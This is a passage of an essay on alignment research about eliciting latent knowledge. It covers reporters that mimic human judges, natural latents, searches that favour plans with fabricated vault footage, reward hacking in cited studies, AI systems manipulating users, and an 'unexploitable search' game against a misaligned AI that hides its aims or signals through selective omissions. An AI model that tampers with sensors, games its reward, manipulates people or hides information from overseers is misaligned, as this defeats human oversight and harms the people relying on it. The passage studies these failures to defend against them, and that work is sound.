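Other critics objected that repetition can't create information. The easy labels and the method's assumptions already imply whatever a reporter concludes from them, so feeding its conclusions back as new labels adds nothing, just as a cautious KWIK learner gains nothing from cases on which its remaining hypotheses already agree. The researchers agreed that nothing can do better than an ideal use of the evidence. They replied that the rounds might be steps in a long calculation that eventually makes full use of it,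 and that nobody knows how much a narrow set of labels implies about strange cases. New sensor data would add information in each round, but mostly about vaults, which doesn't tell the reporter how people use a word.

A related objection starts from two possible worlds in which people label all the easy cases identically but the right answer to some harder case differs. Those labels alone don't determine which world the reporter is in, so a safe reporter must not answer yes in the harder case. The researchers worried that this argument would prove too much, since labelled examples of cats and dogs also fit some unintended rule, yet classifiers learn to tell the animals apart. But ordinary classifiers aren't guaranteed never to be wrong. A reporter with that guarantee must not answer yes whenever two rules remain possible, unless the designer has excluded one of them in advance.

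The argument as stated also requires the promise to be absolute. If each round has a 99% chance of adding only correct labels, given that earlier rounds did so, the chance that every label is still correct falls to about 50% after 69 rounds. The researchers proposed training several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting only the answers on which they all agree. If two reporters each had a 1% error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000. A critic answered that their errors may coincide, since different sensors still observe the same world. Another commenter suggested that confidence should fall as the reporter moves further from the original labels, so that its guesses never count as much as the labels people supplied. The researcher who replied approved of this suggestion.

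The objection most relevant to narrow elicitation is about which cases *C* contains. At first, *C* contains only cases with a definite answer. But the implausible conclusion is about cases where the answer depends on how people would choose to revise their concept, and those cases should not be in *C*. If *C* excludes them, a reporter that covers all of *C* makes no such choices. If *C* includes them, there was never much reason to believe that the developer could always find another useful predictor.

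In the comments, one of the researchers argued that a critic has to reject the existence of a true boundary, the guarantee of progress or the guarantee of safety, and that each is hard to give up. Without a true boundary, for example, it is hard to see what safety would mean. A commenter answered that the boundary need not cover every case. The concept could stay undefined in some cases, and the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those.

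The commenter seems to be right, because a concept can have a clear answer in some cases and not in others. A conservative reporter could answer yes only when yes is clearly right, and treat unsettled cases like a no. Repeating the procedure would then extend the reporter at most to the edge of the clear cases. This leaves open whether a planner could work safely with such a concept. But the suggestion doesn't state the boundary without circularity. If we define the clear cases as those that a safe reporter can eventually reach, we have to explain "safe", and a safe reporter is one that answers yes only when yes is clearly right.

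### Labels that fit many interpretations

The labels may also fail to determine what the reporter's words refer to. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects to names and sets of objects to predicates, and a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation. One can think of training as a search for an interpretation of the predictor's internal states under which people's answers are true. Usually many interpretations meet this condition, and only one of them is the intended one, in which "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of the diamond.

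Suppose the predictor has 20 internal switches, each on or off, so it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. If people label episodes that cover 1,000 of these states, the labels don't determine whether "the diamond is there" is true in the other 1,047,576. So 2^1,047,576 interpretations of the sentence fit every label. A preference for simple interpretations would eliminate most of them, but the simplest one isn't necessarily the intended one.

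Some unintended interpretations are harmless. If "diamond" referred to the predictor's representation of an egg, and "in the vault" applied to the egg exactly when the diamond was in the vault, the reporter would still correctly answer whether the diamond was in the vault. The dangerous interpretations agree with the intended one on the labelled cases but differ from it elsewhere.

A reporter could also predict the labeller's answer, then look for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes it true. Truth under *some* interpretation is a weak requirement. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under at least one interpretation, and the proof shows how to build one. A person fooled by the glass fake will answer that the diamond is there. If that answer is consistent with the person's other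 answers, some interpretation makes them all true. So a reporter's answers must be true of the predictor's states under the intended interpretation, and if "intended" means "the one that gives the right answers", the requirement is circular.

One proposed remedy is to use evidence other than the answers. Researchers who study a network's mechanisms could identify what particular parts of it represent, and could trace a representation from the point in training where it first appears. Learning from their findings would push the reporter to follow the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the researchers made.

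### Judging counterexamples without a definition

One way to avoid circularity is to do without a definition. In the Alignment Research Center thread, Christiano was content with an informal notion of "no ambiguity" as long as people could use it to decide whether a counterexample counts. This works well in the builder's game, where the breaker can drop a disputed case.

The answer only partly helps with choosing training and test questions. Researchers who stage their own episodes can also stick to cases that nobody disputes. But they may need labels for far more episodes than anyone can discuss individually, and the labellers need a common rule for what to leave out. Once the vault is in use, the answer doesn't help at all, because the vault's owner can't replace the plan's outcome with an easier example.

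Christiano thought precise definitions might be very useful for finding a solution, even if nobody needs them to reject the current candidates. He also acknowledged that existing counterexamples might have problems ARC had not noticed, and he invited criticism on both points.

A breaker can reject one method with a single plain failure, so an informal notion of clarity is enough for that purpose. Arguing that elicitation is impossible requires a more precise notion, because the repeated-extension argument concerns everything a reporter might eventually be able to answer, and its conclusion depends on whether *C* contains murky cases.

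### Variables that carry over between models

Another way to avoid circularity is to replace "clear to people" with a mathematical condition that doesn't mention people. Wentworth and Lorell ask in *Natural Latents* (2025) when one agent can be sure that a variable in its model of the world also exists, in some form, in another agent's model.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between them with a latent variable, which neither observes directly. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

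- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂, and vice versa.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. We can measure it in any part of the container, and two well-separated parts have almost nothing else in common.

For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be images from two cameras in the vault. Each image shows whether there is a diamond, and some random specks from that camera's own sensor. If nobody can tamper with the cameras, the presence of the diamond is a natural latent, because either image reveals it and, once we know it, the specks in one image don't help predict the specks in the other.

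Bob may describe the vault in terms of atoms and have no variable called "diamond". But his latent variable has to account for everything the images have in common, including whether they show the diamond. It must therefore determine whether the diamond is there. Otherwise, the images would still be correlated given its value, and it would not satisfy mediation.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use the first image itself as his latent variable, because once we know *X*₁, learning it again adds nothing. Alice's variable can then be a function of Bob's only if it can be worked out from the first image alone. The same reasoning applies to the second image, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from either image alone, which is the redundancy condition.

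The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. The error is measured as entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose the diamond is there half the time and each camera independently gets this wrong in 1% of images. One image leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, it leaves at most twice that, or 0.16 bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. Predicting one batch's majority from the other's leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the coin's bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

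These conditions avoid the circularity in the original definition because they refer only to probabilities. They also simplify the problem of interpretation. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so only their values need to be matched. For a latent with two values, one correctly labelled episode is enough to show which value means "the diamond is there".

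But the choice of observables matters a great deal. Suppose now that a thief can tamper with both cameras, with these invented frequencies:

| What happened | What both cameras show | Is the diamond there? | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Diamond | Yes | 50% |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | No | 45% |
| Theft and tampering | Diamond | No | 5% |

The natural latent is now whether the cameras *show* a diamond. Either image reveals this, and it accounts for everything the images have in common. Whether the real diamond is present no longer meets either condition. One image leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about it, and even when we know the diamond is gone, the first image still helps predict the second. So the variable that is guaranteed to carry over is the one a human simulator would report.

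Other observables could give a better result. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how well two parts of the stone conduct heat, they have the material in common, which is what the owner wants to know. The theorem still requires the owner and the predictor to make the same predictions about these observables. The owner's predictions are usually much worse, so this may hold only for a few simple measurements. An interesting natural latent also doesn't always exist, and a concept can be clear without being natural in this sense. For example, nothing in nature singles out the metre, and other cultures measured length in cubits or yards, but it is usually clear whether a table is longer than a metre.

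Finding a natural latent also doesn't establish which word refers to it, and Wentworth and Lorell leave that to the agents. Suppose the observables are the stone on Monday and the stone on Friday. Both have the same pattern of tiny flaws, which could be a natural latent over the two observables. If a machine replaced every atom between Monday and Friday but preserved the flaws, the pattern would stay the same, and the owner and the predictor could agree on it completely. The owner would still have to decide whether "the same diamond" meant the same pattern.

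## Whether a search for good-looking plans can exploit the boundary

Vague words cause little trouble in conversation because people rarely meet cases where it's unclear whether the words apply, and when they do, they can stop and discuss them. If one situation in 100,000 is borderline, an owner who judges one situation a day will meet a borderline case about once every 274 years. A search through a million plans will include about ten, so even though borderline cases are rare, the search may select one because its footage looks good.

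### Steiner's objection

Charlie Steiner's objection in the Alignment Research Center thread was about this kind of pressure. He accepted that people are basically competent at some judgements, but he did not think one could assume they are competent at every judgement of interest until something goes wrong.

He compared that assumption to treating the real world as "a perturbative approximation to the platonic realm". Physicists use perturbation methods when a problem differs only slightly from an ideal one they can solve, so that small corrections are enough. If human concepts fit the world that closely, the first failures would be small, and people could correct them as they appeared. But a strong search ranks plans by score, and a large error in the score can lift a plan to the top, so the first failure may be the largest one available.

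Narrow elicitation is still possible under this objection, but people need to work out in advance which of their judgements they can rely on and have a rule for the rest.

### Accepting only a clear yes

The main reply is to carry out a plan only if the answer is a clear yes, and to treat "unclear" as "no". The vault's owner then never has to decide whether a stone with replaced atoms is the same diamond. A plan that leads to such a case scores no better than a theft, so the search gains nothing by finding it.

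In the discussion of extending a safe reporter step by step, under the 2022 post *Implications of automated ontology identification*, the commenter who suggested the answer "ambiguous" also thought a planner could work with a reporter that can give that answer. The planner could steer towards outcomes where the answer is definite. For example, people who want a future in which nobody is burning in a volcano don't need to decide whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person, because they can choose a future in which that question doesn't come up.

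This works because a planner needs only one good plan, whereas a classifier has to handle every case it receives. It also makes errors dangerous, because a single bad plan that passes is enough for the planner to choose wrongly.

The rule loses little if Christiano and colleagues are right that doubt about whether people are alive and healthy is already a sign of failure. That premise is a plausible default, but it has exceptions. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient until the heart stops and the brain shows no electrical activity. For some minutes one could argue about whether the patient is alive, even though the operation may be going as planned. Asking how the patient will be the following week would avoid this problem, so the rule depends on choosing both a sensible question and a sensible time for it to refer to.

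The rule removes the vagueness of "diamond" from the decision, but the reporter must still identify clear cases correctly. If it mistakes a glass fake for a diamond, it will report a clear yes and the plan will pass. The rule can also push the search towards the edge of the clear region, where the reporter is most likely to call a doubtful case clear. The protection therefore depends on how often the reporter makes these mistakes and whether the search favours plans that cause them.

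### When the search favours the errors

Suppose a search considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 1,000 keep the diamond safe. The reporter marks all 1,000 as clear and safe, but it also marks 0.1% of the other 999,000 that way. The owner then accepts 1,000 good plans and 999 bad ones. Although the reporter is wrong about only one bad plan in a thousand, about half the accepted plans are bad, because the search considers far more bad plans than good ones.

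That figure assumes the system picks at random among the accepted plans, but a search normally picks the plan with the best-looking footage. Suppose a real diamond can score at most 90 for appearance, because real rooms have dust and poor light, and 1% of the 999 wrongly accepted plans fabricate a scene that scores higher. The search would almost certainly choose one of those roughly ten plans.

| Share of bad plans marked clear and safe | Bad plans accepted | Chance of a bad plan if the system picks at random | Chance of a bad plan if it picks the best-looking |
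|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9% | 63% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | About 1 | 0.1% | 1% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the requirement changes. For the risk to be 1%, a reporter can make about ten times as many errors if the plan is chosen at random as it can if the system picks the best-looking one. A larger search raises the risk. With ten million plans and the error rate in the last row, the reporter would again wrongly accept about ten plans, and the risk would return to about 10%.

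An example from Christiano and colleagues shows how a search can favour errors. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over a certain range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors. About 2% of outcomes look safe, and the diamond is really there in half of them. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature that people can notice without understanding its importance. Among these plans, the chance of tampering is 49%, while the chance of a real defence is still 1%.

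Plans with the feature produce reassuring footage about 50% of the time instead of 2%, so a search that scores plans by their chance of producing reassuring footage will rank them higher. When such a plan produces reassuring footage, the diamond is actually there only about 2% of the time.

Searches in other fields behave similarly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search that rewarded horizontal movement, where falling over scored highly because it produced a lot of movement. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for the ice hockey game NHL26, trained an AI player 20 times from different random starts. Nine runs found a way to score with a snap shot and eleven with a backhand, all from similar positions. Even if the goalkeeper's weakness covered only a tiny share of possible shots, that share would not have predicted how often training found it. Repeating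 the search did not provide an independent check, because the runs kept finding the same few weaknesses.

The evidence that a more directed search picks up more error is weaker. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two ways of searching for a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour in training. CMA-ES concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well, while the other method tried the same number of candidates at random. When the researchers evaluated the finalists again, every CMA-ES finalist scored lower and every random-search finalist scored higher. The drop would be expected if CMA-ES had selected candidates that had scored well by luck. But the random-search finalists were also selected for high scores, so they should have dropped too. The researchers also made this comparison only after seeing the data.

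A preregistered test is more informative. It added a free "reset" action that had not existed during the search, and learning collapsed under the reward that CMA-ES had selected. The system performed worse than one trained on the task alone. The reward's success throughout the search had not protected it against a shortcut that the search never contained.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives some reason for caution about settling doubtful cases as they turn up, for example by ruling that a mirrored dog is not healthy. The researchers trained language models in settings based on regulations and patched the reward as weaknesses came to light. Training turned the patches into signals for further exploration, and the models moved on to other weaknesses. Multiplying the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 made little difference to the share of weaknesses found. Other adjustments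 slowed the search but did not change what the training rewarded. This supports counting "unclear" fully as "no", because a score that only subtracts something for doubt can still favour a doubtful plan with excellent footage.

### What the rule costs

The rule rejects good plans that are new enough to make the reporter uncertain, and some of these may be the most valuable. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the capacity that produces useless solutions that score highly also produced AlphaGo strategies that went against centuries of human intuition about Go.

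Refusing good plans can also make the accepted ones less trustworthy. In the earlier example, suppose that 700 of the 1,000 safe plans involve an unfamiliar defence and the reporter labels them unclear. If it still wrongly accepts 999 bad plans, the bad share of accepted plans rises from 50% to 77%. If it also refuses 90% of those bad plans, the share falls to 25%. Being stricter helps only when it removes a larger share of the bad plans than of the good ones. A reporter that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar may not do this, because fabricated footage can look ordinary.

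Sometimes no plan gets a clear yes. Suppose a fire reaches the vault, and the only plan that saves anything splits the diamond in two. It may be unclear whether "the diamond" survives the split, but it will burn if nobody acts. The rule gives both outcomes the same verdict, although almost any owner would prefer the two pieces. An owner therefore needs some way to compare the plan with doing nothing.

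Asking a more practical question may help. Another commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggested that a person who asks whether the diamond is in the vault may really want to know whether they will be able to spend it. The commenter did not expect a reporter to substitute that question by itself, but the owner can. "Can I sell what is left for at least half the original price?" could have a definite answer after the fire, and the rule can then apply to it.

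### Drift by small steps

Each plan in a series can pass the rule even though the series leads to an outcome the rule would have excluded. Suppose a machine replaces 1% of the diamond's original atoms every night. Each morning the owner asks whether this is the same stone as the evening before, and by any ordinary standard it is. After 100 nights none of the original atoms remain, and it is unsettled whether this is the stone the owner put in the vault.

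The owner can guard against this by comparing the stone with the original as well as with yesterday's stone. Comparison with the original suits a diamond, which the owner wants to keep as it is, but it would be a poor way to protect a person. People at sixty differ greatly from who they were at ten, and a rule that rejected any large change from childhood would prevent them from growing up, which most people want to do.

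This matters for the larger plan of Christiano and colleagues, who hope to guide powerful AI using only narrow answers. A person judges what happens to them over the next 24 hours, instead of asking an AI how good the distant future will be. If one possible version of them tomorrow has eaten and another has missed a meal, they will probably prefer to hand the decision to the first. That future self chooses the next delegate in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI then picks an action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

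Small errors can add up along the chain. If each day's choice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a lasting mistake, and the chances were independent, a ten-year chain would have about a 3% chance of avoiding every such mistake. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially unavoidable. People already make daily choices that shape who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade". A person can also be as cautious about change under this scheme as in life without AI.

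The comparison with ordinary life is fair as long as the errors are accidental, but nobody in ordinary life searches through millions of possible chains for one in which every step looks acceptable and the last delegate is easily pleased. Christiano and colleagues address a version of this problem in a footnote. They suggest delegating to a range of possible people instead of one favourite when there is "adverse selection", meaning that the delegate someone picks is unusually likely to choose badly.

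### Manipulation that leaves every answer clear

Subtle manipulation is a harder case because it can leave every narrow question clear. A person who can tell whether they have eaten or been shot may still be unable to tell that a clever talker has led them to a position they would not really endorse. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus with few short-term effects that slowly changes a person's values. In such cases the reporter can truthfully give a clear yes to every question about whether the person is fed, healthy and free.

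Narrow elicitation deliberately leaves out clever plans that work for reasons people can't understand. A reporter may attribute anything people can't understand to chance, so narrow elicitation can't distinguish such a plan from noise in the environment. Knowing why the person on camera looks the same as yesterday doesn't help when the cause of a later change looked like one of many ordinary accidents.

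Their proposed answer relies on manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Before watching the ten-second advertisement that leads to a life of making paperclips, the viewer has no strong preference among many possible advertisements. Nearly all versions of the viewer who see a different one will later think a world full of paperclips is bad. So the AI should evaluate that world by averaging the judgments of the possible viewers who look equally good in advance, without having to detect the manipulation or explain how it works.

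For example, suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements and one is manipulative. Its viewer rates the paperclip future at 100, while the other 999 possible viewers rate it at 5. All of them rate an ordinary future at 60. If the AI consults only the viewer who exists, the paperclip future wins by 100 to 60. If it averages over all 1,000, the paperclip future gets about 5 and loses. But if 600 of the advertisements were manipulative, the paperclip future would average 62 and win again. The method therefore depends on most of the alternatives being free of manipulation.

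An outside attacker makes that condition harder to meet, because the AI would have to consider what the attacker might have done differently as well as its own possible actions. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI able to predict an attacker's influence, even in abstract terms, could also estimate these alternatives. They call this plausible but far from certain, and say it may need more than a solution to narrow elicitation.

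The AI could also find it easier to change its users so that they are easily satisfied than to help them. One proposed safeguard is to have each possible future evaluated by someone who does not live in it, so that changing the people in that future would not improve its score.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer without any manipulation. Suppose that people reason well only in air close to the mixture they are used to, and slowly lose their sanity in most others. If the AI averages over many possible atmospheres, the sane conclusions will look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore override the average when there is evidence that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. This applies the familiarity test to the people making the judgement, and it is still hard to decide which similarities matter. The researchers present the whole approach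 as their best guess and say that a formal version would face many complications.

### Unexploitable search

Averaging changes how the AI judges a plan, while another approach changes how it chooses among plans that look equally good. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists among its research questions how to ensure that random errors have no structure that could subvert what people intend. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from the institute, addresses a closely related problem. Many tasks have many acceptable answers, and a misaligned AI could choose among them to serve a purpose of its own.

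The post's example is an AI that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. Each answer may score well, so the harm comes from the pattern of omissions. The post's aim is that an AI earning nearly the best possible visible reward should be unable to do well on a secret second reward or, put another way, to convey much hidden information through its choices.

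Choosing at random among the good answers would achieve this, and would also undo the preference for fabricated footage in the vault example. The difficulty is choosing at random in ways that matter. A reward for variety in wording could lead a programming model to vary the names of its variables while everything important stays the same. The post proposes a game between two AI players instead:

1. Bob privately picks a test that labels some answers "evil".
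2. Alice, who can't see the test, gives an answer.
3. If the test does not flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer, scoring about as well, that it does not flag.

Bob's label can be arbitrary, since its purpose is to punish predictability. Suppose there are ten equally good answers and Bob's test flags one. If Alice gives the same answer 60% of the time, Bob can catch her 60% of the time by flagging that answer, but if she chooses evenly among the ten, he catches her only 10% of the time. With unlimited computing power, the stable outcome is for Alice to spread her choices evenly over all the high-scoring answers.

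Choosing evenly among those answers is safe only if enough of them are good. The post assumes that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score, such as the same program without its hidden flaw. At least half of Alice's answers should then be good. That could be a strong protection against a secret aim that needs many choices to work together. If the aim needed 20 particular choices and each had an independent chance of one half, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. But a guarantee of one half is far too weak for a vault, where one bad plan loses the diamond. The post covers only settings where no single failure is a catastrophe.

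A critic in the comments doubted that the game leads in the right direction. If Bob's tests can detect harmful answers, he can also reverse the tests to flag harmless ones. An Alice who would otherwise always behave well would then have a reason to give harmful answers some of the time. The critic also saw no way to get from harm half the time to almost none. One reply was that good answers should usually far outnumber harmful ones, so always behaving well is already close to choosing evenly among all possible answers. Another was that the more realistic goal is to stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden aim across many tasks. Preventing every harmful answer would take a much stronger assumption, and the person replying doubted that it would hold for flaws hidden in code.

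The critic preferred to penalise an AI each time it departs from what a person would have done. That would discourage choices that look strange by human standards, whatever their purpose. The reply was that such a penalty needs a continuing supply of human examples and could keep the system near human ability.

The post leaves open how the game would work with limited computing power and training data. In the comments, one of its defenders described an experiment that would be convincing. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it on the game and measure whether the rate of flaws returned to its original level within a reasonable number of steps.
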